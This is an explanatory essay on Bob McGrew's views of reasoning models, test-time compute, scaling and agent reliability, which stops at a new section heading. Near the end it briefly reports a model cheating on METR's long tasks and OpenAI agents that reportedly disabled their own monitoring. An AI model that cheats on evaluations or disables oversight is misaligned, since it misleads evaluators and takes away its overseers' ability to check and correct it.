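# Bob McGrew on reasoning models and test-time compute

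## Who Bob McGrew is and what he means by reasoning

Bob McGrew is a technology executive who was chief research officer of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, until November 2024. OpenAI released the first widely available reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Reasoning models are language models that write out a long line of working before they answer. McGrew holds that they were the decisive recent advance in AI and supplied the last fundamental idea a human-level system needs. He also claims that longer thinking is a new way to put computing power into a model, that it mainly helps with long, structured tasks and software agents, and that nobody will need a new fundamental idea before 2035.

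### Career and interests

McGrew was one of the earliest employees of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Former Research Chief Raises $70M to Automate Manufacturing With AI* (2026). He left around 2015, intending to start a robotics company, and learned deep learning by teaching a robot to play checkers from camera images. This persuaded him that it was the wrong time to start a robotics company. He joined OpenAI in 2017, when it was still a nonprofit laboratory, and worked on a humanoid robot hand that learned to solve a Rubik's Cube. In an interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, available on VoiceTube with automatic subtitles, he says that this project and a program that played the video game Dota 2 strengthened the laboratory's belief in scale, the idea that a neural network will generalise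 if it is given far more experience. OpenAI then shut its robotics and games teams to concentrate on language models.

He announced his resignation soon after o1-preview came out, and has said that the timing was no coincidence. As he saw it, he had finished most of what he came to do. (Sequoia Capital's web summary of a later interview calls him OpenAI's former chief technology officer, which is a mistake.)

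In 2025 he started Arda, a company whose software turns product designs into assembly instructions and factory layouts. The press first reported on it in March 2026, when it was raising $70 million. It launched publicly that October with $232 million in total funding and a valuation of $1.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI’s former research chief launches Arda at a $1.5bn valuation*). Its first customer was the weapons maker Anduril. McGrew describes the product as an agent that does for manufacturing engineers what coding assistants do for programmers, so he now has a financial stake in one of his predictions.

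He makes his case in three interviews. He gave the first to the podcast Unsupervised Learning on 18 December 2024, a little over a month after he left OpenAI. Wallstreetcn's *Former OpenAI Chief Scientist* (2024) prints it in a machine translation that is a fair guide to his arguments but not his wording. He spoke to Y Combinator in January 2025 for its series How to Build the Future. He makes the case most fully in *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* (2025), an episode of the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital's podcast Training Data, released on 17 June 2025. Only the first interview clearly predates Arda.

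### From GPT-4 to o1

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It learns to do this in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by predicting the next token across a huge body of text. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, got most of its knowledge from this stage. McGrew says pre-training gives a model an intuitive sense of how to answer a question.

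A model that answers by intuition does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, whether the next word is trivial or the answer to a hard sum. The simplest way for it to do more computation on a hard question is to write more tokens before committing to an answer. Researchers call that intermediate text a chain of thought, and they call the computation a model does while answering, rather than while learning, test-time compute. When they say that a model "thinks for longer", they usually mean that it writes a longer chain. The model also predicts each new line from the lines it has already written, so later steps can use earlier partial results.

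In OpenAI's talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (3 October 2024), Giambattista Parascandolo, who joined OpenAI in 2021 to work on reasoning, showed that GPT-3 could give better answers without retraining if it was told to work through a problem first. One of his early test questions asked how many kilograms of potatoes a shop sold if it sold 29 bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, each weighing 7 kilograms. When asked directly, GPT-3 answered 46, which is the number of bags. When asked to think first, it calculated 203 kilograms for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, and gave the correct total of 322. In another test, the model had to count the items in a long list. It answered 20 and assigned a probability of only 2 per cent to the correct answer, 14. When told to break the task down, it went through the items and reached 14.

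Parascandolo's chains were not robust and could not run for long. More time did not help much either. He remarks that GPT-2 could solve about the same range of problems with months to work as it did in milliseconds. He wanted a model that could solve a wider range of problems as it spent more time.

OpenAI got there with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The company was vague about the details at the launch. Its research lead, Jerry Tworek, would say only that o1 had a new optimisation algorithm and a training dataset made for the purpose, according to *OpenAI releases o1, its first model with ‘reasoning’ abilities*. In outline, though, the general method is simple:

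1. Researchers take a pre-trained model and give it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions or programs that must pass a test.
2. The model writes many chains of thought for each problem, and each chain ends in an answer.
3. The training software scores the answers and adjusts the model so that the kind of working that led to correct ones becomes more likely.
4. The cycle repeats over a very large number of problems.

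This procedure doesn't specify what good working looks like. Ahmed El-Kishky, another of the o1 researchers, said in the same talk that the model developed several habits in training that nobody had asked for. It would notice and fix its mistakes, drop an unpromising approach for another, or split a hard problem into smaller ones. His main example was a cipher. The researchers showed o1 a string of nonsense letters that decodes to "think step by step" and asked it to decode a second string by the same method. In its chain of thought, the model tested and discarded anagrams and simple letter substitutions before it found the rule, which is to take the letters in pairs and average their positions in the alphabet. (O and Y, the 15th and 25th letters, give T, the 20th.) The decoded message was that there are three Rs in "strawberry", a joke about earlier models, which often miscounted them.

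GPT-4 could write out its working if a user asked, but the prompt gave little control over how well it did so. By default, o1 writes out its working before it answers, at much greater length, and OpenAI has trained it to make that working useful. A task that took GPT-4 a few seconds could take o1 between half a minute and several minutes. The first version of o1 could not browse the web or handle images and files, and it was weaker on factual knowledge than GPT-4o, the standard model at the time.

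McGrew uses "post-training" more narrowly than many researchers, who apply it to all training after pre-training, including reinforcement learning for reasoning. He reserves the term for shaping a model's personality and treats reasoning as a separate stage. In his view, adding compute to pre-training or reasoning raises intelligence predictably, but personality doesn't improve that way and requires a great deal of human judgement about how an agent should act.

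### The missing scratch pad

McGrew uses arithmetic to explain what reasoning supplied that bigger models could not. Any educated adult can multiply two five-digit numbers, but hardly anyone can do it the moment they hear the question. Long multiplication takes twenty-five single-digit products, plus carrying and adding up five rows. People manage because they can stop and use a scratch pad, on paper or in their heads. Early language models, "even GPT-3", as he told Sequoia Capital, had no scratch pad and had to answer immediately.

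McGrew says that few examples of human thinking exist for a model to imitate, since "your thoughts are inside your head". Almost everything that people publish is the finished product, such as a proof without the failed attempts or a program without the hour of confusion that preceded it. Parascandolo likewise observes that people don't write down their inner monologue. A model therefore could not learn to reason well by imitation. It had to develop its own chain of thought through reinforcement learning, which rewards a result without needing a human demonstration of how to reach it.

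The argument is good but somewhat overstated. Textbooks, worked solutions and answers on technical forums are full of intermediate steps, and if the training data had contained none, telling GPT-3 to think first would presumably have achieved nothing. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* explains that a model can break one big sum into a series of small ones only if it has seen many examples of sums broken down that way. Published text mostly leaves out the wrong turns and how somebody noticed them, and El-Kishky reports that these habits emerged in o1. McGrew himself qualifies the claim by saying "almost all" of the data, and he grants that step-by-step prompting had given glimmers of the idea.

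The other difficulty is McGrew's inference that a trained chain of thought would be more powerful than pre-training, which he says OpenAI knew because the data on human thinking is missing. The missing data explains why imitation falls short, but it doesn't show that trial and error will fill the gap, and for some years trial and error didn't. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already does some of the time. If each step in a chain is unreliable, long chains nearly always go wrong and there is no success to reward. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, says the same method applied to GPT-2 would have yielded almost nothing, just as a pigeon does not get better at chess by thinking hard about it. So when McGrew says the model had to work out its own chain of thought, he is describing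 a model that pre-training had already made fairly capable.

### How the idea developed at OpenAI

McGrew dates the beginning to 2020, when OpenAI had trained GPT-3 but not released it. He recalls looking at the result with Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and Alec Radford, three leading researchers there, and says that "it was fairly obvious internally what the roadmap was." They would scale up pre-training to reach GPT-4, and add images and other kinds of data until they had a model that could operate a computer. They were also starting to experiment with test-time compute. As evidence that the plan was that old, he mentions an early project on computer use. One of the two people on it went with Amodei and others when they left to found Anthropic, and the other later developed Operator, OpenAI's agent for using a computer.

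Work on reasoning itself began after that departure, in 2021. By then, he told Unsupervised Learning, OpenAI was already discussing how to apply reinforcement learning to language models. By his account, the field's capabilities changed in the years up to 2024, but its idea of what it needed to do stayed nearly the same.

Brown remembers more doubt. He came to OpenAI from game-playing AI, where he had seen enormous gains from letting a program think before it moved. Over a meal in late 2021, he told Sutskever that human-level AI was far off because language models had no general way of reasoning and finding one would take a long time. Sutskever agreed that they lacked one but thought finding it might not be so hard. Brown did not know that Sutskever and others were already working on it. He says they had some success but no finished method. The evidence gradually improved, and around October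 or November 2023 Brown felt sure that this was the next paradigm.

Even then his colleagues disagreed, first about what they had found. Many of them valued reasoning and reinforcement learning for data efficiency, meaning more learning from each example. They expected to run out of good training text before they ran out of computing power, and learning more from the same text would delay this. On this view, test-time compute was irrelevant. Brown thinks the methods were more data-efficient but also equivalent to a huge increase in compute, which McGrew stresses.

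They also argued about money and compute. OpenAI was smaller in 2023 and had less compute, so any resources for reasoning had to be taken from other projects. Brown calls the decision very controversial. One colleague, who believed OpenAI was exaggerating the importance of the new models, left for a rival lab before the launch and changed their mind only after seeing that lab redirect its whole research agenda in response. Kowatek's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, quotes a speaker involved in the work who remembers it differently, saying that the company saw the evidence and responded, "This makes sense, let's push on it."

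These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Brown also says that when he joined and read Sutskever's internal documents from 2021 and 2022, he was struck by how clearly they described where things were going. That supports McGrew's account of what the research leadership, which included him, had in mind. But knowing the direction did not give them a method, and the staff who had to find one did not agree until quite late on what it was for or how much it was worth. Brown's comment on the episode is that "the best research is obvious in retrospect". McGrew's memory of a legible roadmap matters because he relies on it when he looks ahead to 2035.

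OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. According to the accompanying post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had their own reasoning models within months. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. It could use tools during its chain of thought, whereas o1-preview could only work with its own text. McGrew says the team had wanted tool use while they were still training o1, and that it took about six months to build and release because it was difficult to implement. He sees it as a sign of how many easy improvements remained, but warns that the next step would be much less obvious.

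## First claim: longer thinking is a new way to add compute

McGrew starts with how much compute it takes to improve a model by pre-training alone. "The intelligence of a model is log linear in the amount of compute" that goes into training it, he told Sequoia Capital, so each equal step in ability requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If one step takes ten times the compute, two steps take a hundred times. He thinks pre-training works very well and hasn't hit a wall, but that its returns were always going to diminish.

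In the December 2024 interview that Wallstreetcn translated, McGrew says that GPT-3 took about 100 times more effective compute than GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 100 times more than GPT-3. (A machine summary of the original recording on the site TubeGraph gives the same figures.) Effective compute is raw computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. McGrew says better algorithms contribute a factor of 1.5 to 3, and he considers even that impressive. With a threefold gain from algorithms, hardware still has to supply a factor of about 33. A pre-training run already occupies a whole data centre for months, so a much bigger run needs a new one, which takes years to build. McGrew expected a model with only a tenfold increase to come first, as GPT-3.5 had come before GPT-4.

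Training text is also running short. In the interview on VoiceTube, McGrew says that a lab that keeps scaling pre-training the old way will eventually hit a "data wall", and that the field was getting close to it in early 2025.

Longer thinking avoids both limits, because a model can write a longer chain of thought in an existing data centre and without more human text. McGrew compares this with Moore's law, a term he uses loosely for the steady growth of computing power. He describes that growth as the sum of many small S-curves, each of which rises quickly and then flattens, though together they look like one exponential curve. For decades, chips improved because smaller transistors could run faster without using more power per unit of area. When that stopped, companies such as Nvidia found other ways to improve them. On this analogy, pre-training is a curve that has begun to flatten and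 reasoning is one that has just begun to rise. The analogy gives no reason to expect a replacement on time, but McGrew could point to reasoning as one that had already arrived.

McGrew said pre-training would still be useful in 2025, mainly for improving architectures so that a model could write long chains of thought more efficiently or make better use of a long context (the text it can consider at once). A lab that changes the architecture has to pre-train the new model from scratch and then repeat the reasoning training.

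### The 10,000-fold and 100-fold figures

McGrew's main example compares a model that takes a few seconds to answer with one that takes several hours. He says the slower one uses about 10,000 times more compute. Three seconds multiplied by 10,000 is 30,000 seconds, or a little over eight hours, so his figure is right if the model writes at a steady rate. On his own scale, a 10,000-fold increase is two GPT generations. He adds the condition that the model must be able to use the time. He sees no theoretical reason why the method that stretched thinking from seconds to minutes should not stretch it to hours or days, though he expects the scaling to be hard.

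He also says o1 was, by various measures, a 100-fold increase in compute over GPT-4, though he doesn't say what the measures were. An increase that large would make o1 a full new generation, and he thinks some people missed this because OpenAI named it o1 instead of GPT-5. The figure could refer to thinking time, since three seconds multiplied by 100 is five minutes. He could also mean that a GPT-4-style model would have needed 100 times the training compute to perform as well as o1.

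Either way, the comparison mixes compute used for training with compute used for answering. A training run happens once and benefits every later answer, while longer thinking has to be repeated for each question. A much larger pre-training run also tends to improve a model generally, including its knowledge of facts, whereas longer thinking cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. The hundredfold figure therefore makes sense for a hard mathematics problem but not for a question that only requires recalling a fact.

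### From o1 to the mathematics olympiad

OpenAI's launch post for o1 reported results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question qualifying paper for the US olympiad team. GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74 per cent with one attempt at each problem. o1's score rose to 83 per cent when it made 64 attempts and gave the most common answer, and to 93 per cent when a scoring program chose the best of 1,000 attempts.

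The post also included graphs of o1's accuracy on the exam, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used for answering. Accuracy rose fairly steadily in both, but the compute axes were logarithmic, so each further gain required multiplying the compute again. Longer thinking has the same diminishing returns as pre-training. Its advantage in 2024 was that OpenAI was still at the low end of the curve, where each gain took little extra compute.

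A line of that kind is weak evidence that the model was thinking well. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that brute force produces similar lines. If a model with no reasoning training tries each problem repeatedly, the share of problems it solves at least once also rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of tries. Ord guesses that o1 did better than this, since otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop, but he says the published data cannot show by how much.

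The olympiad result of July 2025 is stronger. Three OpenAI researchers, Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, led work on a model that reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They describe it in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. The answers were full written proofs, which a computer cannot check against an answer key. OpenAI hired former olympiad medallists to grade them, and the three who graded each proof all agreed on whether it was correct. The interviewer says thinking time grew roughly a thousandfold in a year, from about a tenth of a minute to about 100 minutes, and Brown adds that the system ran a lot of computation in parallel. The team used general techniques and no formal proof software.

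This covers about three of the four factors of ten in McGrew's example, and the model clearly used the time. The result doesn't isolate the effect of thinking time, because the model and its training had also changed. The team also used a lot of compute on the sixth problem, and the model replied that it had no answer. Wei says that models of the time were better at problems made of many small steps than at ones that depend on a leap of insight. He also estimates that a piece of research mathematics takes 1,500 hours of human time. Brown points out that testing a model that thinks for that long would take 1,500 hours, a practical limit McGrew doesn't mention. Parallel work can shorten the wait, but a long chain of reasoning still has to run from beginning to end.

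### What reasoning added to the same base model

In December 2024, McGrew said it would be interesting to compare the progress from a future GPT-4.5, with its larger pre-training run, against the progress from reinforcement learning. The data for a fair comparison came out two years later. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pre-training losses of the company's models. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and noted that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. He also scored both companies' models on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The OpenAI figures below come from a Chinese account,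 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had much better pre-training than o1 but scored lower. It gained 10 points over GPT-4o, while o1 gained 15.5 and o3 gained 22 with hardly any change in loss. If GPT-4.5 was the tenfold step that McGrew expected, and if the score rises with the logarithm of compute, o1's gain was equivalent to using about 35 times as much pre-training compute, and o3's to using about 160 times as much. This is a rough estimate from four models, and McGrew was comparing o1 with the original GPT-4, which was weaker than GPT-4o. Still, it suggests that his hundredfold figure was about the right size.

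Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training loss, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports scores of 130, 133 and 140. The larger jump came with 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model.

Other evidence broadly supports this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the research group's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before. That date is five months before o1-preview, so the link with reasoning rests only on roughly matching timing. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, strengthens the link by looking at each company separately. The rate of improvement roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both speed-ups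 came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic took up later.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much of the recent progress did not come from pre-training. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted their scores on Epoch's index from their release dates and their base models' pre-training loss. Among models with equal pre-training loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (between 35 and 75 per cent) came from something other than better pre-training. That share includes longer thinking and every other improvement in later training. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

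### Who pays for longer thinking

These figures combine the gains from reinforcement learning with the gains from writing longer answers. Ord tried to separate the two in *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* by comparing models at the same answer length, then removing the length limit on the reasoning model. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, reinforcement learning added 6 percentage points at equal length. Answers up to 30 times as long added another 28, or 82 per cent of the total gain. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reinforcement learning added 9 points at equal length, but most of the gain again came from longer answers.

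This supports McGrew's view that reasoning is a way of using compute. It also means that every use requires more compute. A company can let one model think for hours in its existing data centre, but it would have to build many more to do the same for every user. McGrew's claim that longer thinking needs no new data centre is therefore true of a research result or a single hard problem, but much less true of a popular product.

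Ord adds in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that more training is a poor substitute for longer answers. Using OpenAI's published benchmark results, he estimates that a gain that takes 100 times more compute when answering takes about 10,000 times more in reinforcement learning. Companies could afford increases of that size at first because they had spent so little on this kind of training. Ord expects such increases to become impractical soon, and most further gains to have to come from longer, more expensive answers.

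Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind the 10,000-fold figure are thin, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. A company may need a very expensive chain of thought to reach a new level, but it won't pay that price for long. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to how Ord counts the cost. A model writes more when it takes on bigger tasks, just as a person would need more hours, so on this view longer thinking is a burden only if the model's cost rises as a share of what a human would charge for the same task.

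Ord's exchange rate also cannot hold for every model. A model with no reasoning training would gain little from 100 times more thinking, because it would lose track of its reasoning. Reinforcement learning satisfies McGrew's condition that the model can use the time, and Ord agrees that it teaches models to do so. In an earlier paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he also considers a way to avoid repeating the long thinking each time the model is used. A laboratory can let a model think for a long time during training and then teach a later model to reach the same answers quickly. The compute for long thinking is then spent once, as it is for pre-training.

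Reasoning training cannot avoid the data-centre limit for long. In *How far can reasoning models scale?*, published in May 2025, Epoch AI noted that OpenAI had used about ten times more compute for o3's reasoning training than for o1's, only a few months apart. At that rate, reasoning training would match the biggest training runs of any kind within about a year. After that it could grow only as fast as the supply of compute, which was then growing about fourfold a year. By November 2025 Sutskever was saying that companies used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, although he gave talk on Twitter as his source. If he was right, training could scale this way without waiting for new data centres for little more than a year. McGrew also expected progress in reasoning to slow as the easy improvements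 ran out.

### Whether the training adds new abilities

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, question whether reinforcement learning adds any ability. They gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when given hundreds. The researchers conclude that the training made models more likely to find solutions they could already reach, and slightly narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

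Some of the untrained models' successes may have been lucky guesses, although the researchers checked a sample of the reasoning by hand and found sound solutions. A more serious problem is that they studied fairly small models with far less reinforcement learning than a leading laboratory uses. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. It could then solve some problems that the original model failed however many attempts it had.

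Even if Yue and colleagues are right, McGrew's claim still holds. A user with a hard problem usually cannot pick the one correct answer out of several hundred, so a model that finds it on the first attempt is far more useful. Their result does weaken the comparison with a new GPT generation, which should be able to solve problems its predecessor could not.

### Algorithms or data centres

McGrew's account of pre-training fits OpenAI well up to the end of 2025. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) observes that the company's pre-training loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all its progress in that time came from reasoning and other later training. But in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026)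 calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, on a small body of its own code. Ivanov found that the choice of test text made little difference for open models, which counts somewhat against Ord's explanation.

If new data centres opened around the start of 2026, McGrew's argument implies a long plateau followed by a sudden fall. Anthropic's record is harder for him to explain. Its loss stayed at 0.279 for the three Sonnet models, then dropped to 0.250 in April 2026 and later to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, according to 机器之心. Yet Kaplan says that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25,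 so these models used at most five times as much. For them to be even one full generation beyond GPT-4, at 100 times the effective compute, better methods must have supplied a factor of at least 20, whereas McGrew allowed for a factor of three.

Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. The disagreement is partly about what counts as algorithmic progress. McGrew was talking about the efficiency of pre-training, and he treats reasoning as a separate source of compute. But OpenAI got from GPT-4o to o1 by changing how it trained the model, with no improvement in pre-training loss, and a better training method is algorithmic progress by any ordinary definition. McGrew underestimated algorithms whether or not reasoning counts. If it does, his own hundredfold estimate for o1 is far above his limit of three, and if it doesn't, he still has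 to explain how Anthropic's pre-training improved so much in such modest runs.

He was closer to right about the importance of compute in general. Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need enormous amounts for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. Compute and algorithmic improvements are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements do little or nothing in small training runs but help in large ones. A laboratory without much compute might try such an idea, see no benefit and drop it.

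## Second claim: the gains go to long, structured tasks and to agents

McGrew thinks people had reasonable doubts, before o1-preview was released, about whether users would find a use for it. In the December 2024 interview published by Wallstreetcn, he says a GPT-4-level model can already handle most of what people ask a chatbot, such as who the fourth Roman emperor was or how to heat basmati rice. Thinking for hours instead of seconds adds nothing to answers like these, but it helps with structured problems that take many steps, where the later steps have to fit the earlier ones.

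His main example is programming. Another is a policy brief, a long document that must stay coherent throughout. He admits that most people who aren't programmers seldom face such tasks, and he is most excited about agents, which are models that take a series of actions for someone. In the VoiceTube interview, he describes reasoning as the ability to sustain a coherent chain of thought that makes steady progress on a problem, and says the techniques that produce it also apply to taking action. An agent that books a trip has to keep track of its goal, notice when a step has failed and try another way. o1 learned to do much the same things in training. These skills are especially important for an agent that operates a computer by mouse and keyboard, because it may use 10 to 100 times as many tokens as one that connects to a program directly.

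In June 2025 he was more specific about software, telling Sequoia Capital that agents were suited to fixing a bug, reorganising existing code or translating an old COBOL program into Python. Such work needs "relatively little taste" and "has a clear outcome", he said. People still had to make design choices whose effects on speed, or on later changes to the user interface, are hard to foresee, and to understand the program well enough to split up a problem that had become too complicated for the model.

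McGrew counts both tasks with clear outcomes and long, structured tasks as good uses of reasoning. Some long, structured tasks, such as writing a policy brief, produce work that a computer can't check for correctness. Models have since improved much faster at tasks where a computer can check the result.

He expects less from reasoning in two other areas, a model's personality and experiments in the physical world. He calls personality a "thick problem", one that needs human judgement more than compute. He thought models would probably be able to propose hypotheses and plan experiments before any machine could carry them out.

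### What an extra nine costs

McGrew calls reliability the most immediate obstacle to agents. An agent that works alone for an hour and goes wrong has wasted the hour, and if it can spend money or send emails, it can also do serious damage. McGrew's rule of thumb is that each extra nine of reliability, from 90 to 99 per cent or from 99 to 99.9, takes about ten times as much compute. A reasoning model can use the extra compute by thinking for longer. If a model does a task in 30 seconds with 90 per cent reliability, it would need 5 minutes to reach 99 per cent and 50 minutes to reach 99.9.

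Small differences in reliability matter because errors compound. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps and any failure ruins the result. With 90 per cent success at each step, the agent finishes the task about 12 per cent of the time. With 99 per cent it finishes 82 per cent of the time, and with 99.9 per cent it finishes 98 per cent of the time.

McGrew gives no data for the rule, and OpenAI's own launch results for o1 don't follow it. On the AIME mathematics exam, o1 got 26 per cent of the problems wrong with one attempt and 7 per cent wrong when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. The rule predicts that a thousandfold increase in compute will cut errors a thousandfold, but here it cut them less than fourfold. This suggests that some errors persist even with far more compute. It doesn't refute McGrew, because making many separate attempts is a cruder use of compute than one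 long chain of thought, and competition problems are harder than booking a trip.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a similar pattern in GPT-5. Among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating the work can help only with the mixed third. The 20-step calculation assumes that failures are random, which poorly describes tasks that a model fails every time.

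### How long a task models can do

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of progress on long tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts each model's chance of success from the length of the task. A model's 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50 per cent, and its 80 per cent horizon is defined the same way. Horizons measure difficulty by how long people take, and agents usually finish the same tasks several times faster.

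The figures below for o3 and GPT-5 come from a forum post by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The rest come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which tabulates METR's data. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, so the two groups of figures are not perfectly comparable.

| Model | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 1 h 32 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
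| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 h | 49 min |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 h | 66 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 h | 70 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 h | 90 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 h | 3.1 h |

In one year the best 50 per cent horizon grew about elevenfold and the best 80 per cent horizon about ninefold. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimated that the best public models had 50 per cent horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 80 per cent horizon has usually been four to ten times shorter than the 50 per cent one. If that still holds, the longest tasks these models can complete four times out of five are somewhere between about 3 and 7 hours long.

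The individual figures are uncertain. METR's 95 per cent interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that plausible errors in the human times could raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3 but would hardly change the doubling time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses the data and finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for a model, so a tenfold rise from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By Metavert's account, horizons rose from about 4 minutes to between 15 and 30 minutes during 2024, the year of o1. That increase is therefore weaker evidence about reasoning than the longer climb since.

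The gap between the two horizons also allows a rough check on McGrew's estimate, given to Unsupervised Learning, that a nine represents a year or two of work. METR's curve has the form p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Mythos Preview, the two horizons give a b of about 0.8. On that curve, a task the model completes 99 per cent of the time has to be about 20 times shorter than one it completes 90 per cent of the time. To go from 90 to 99 per cent on tasks of the same length, the model's horizon would have to grow about 20-fold, which takes about 15 months at METR's latest doubling rate. The other 2026 models give between 13 and 21 months, so all the results fall within McGrew's range.

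This check doesn't test the effect of compute, and it extends the curve well beyond the data. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

According to Metavert, METR's reviewers found that at least 16 per cent of models' apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that its time horizon was 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers neither figure reliable.

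McGrew uses "reliability" to mean that an agent finishes its task correctly. An agent can do that and still take actions nobody authorised. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond routine instructions, possibly because they were too persistent (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). McGrew doesn't discuss losing control of AI in the Y Combinator or Sequoia interviews.

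### Mathematics and the value of a checker

Mathematics is the clearest success for long, structured reasoning. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

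This goes far beyond McGrew's examples, and it fits his claim that reasoning suits long, structured problems. It doesn't show that an agent could have done the job alone, because according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end.

The proof also shows a way around the arithmetic of nines. Lean rejects faulty steps, so the model can keep trying until it finds a correct one. Without any correction, a model that wrote 17 million lines with an average of one random error per million would produce a faultless proof about once in 24 million attempts. Automated tests give programmers a weaker version of this help, but someone writing a policy brief has no such checker, so an early mistake can remain in the finished document.

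McGrew's rule therefore matters most for work that is hard to check. Labs also find it hardest to train models for this kind of work with reinforcement learning.

### From mathematics to law

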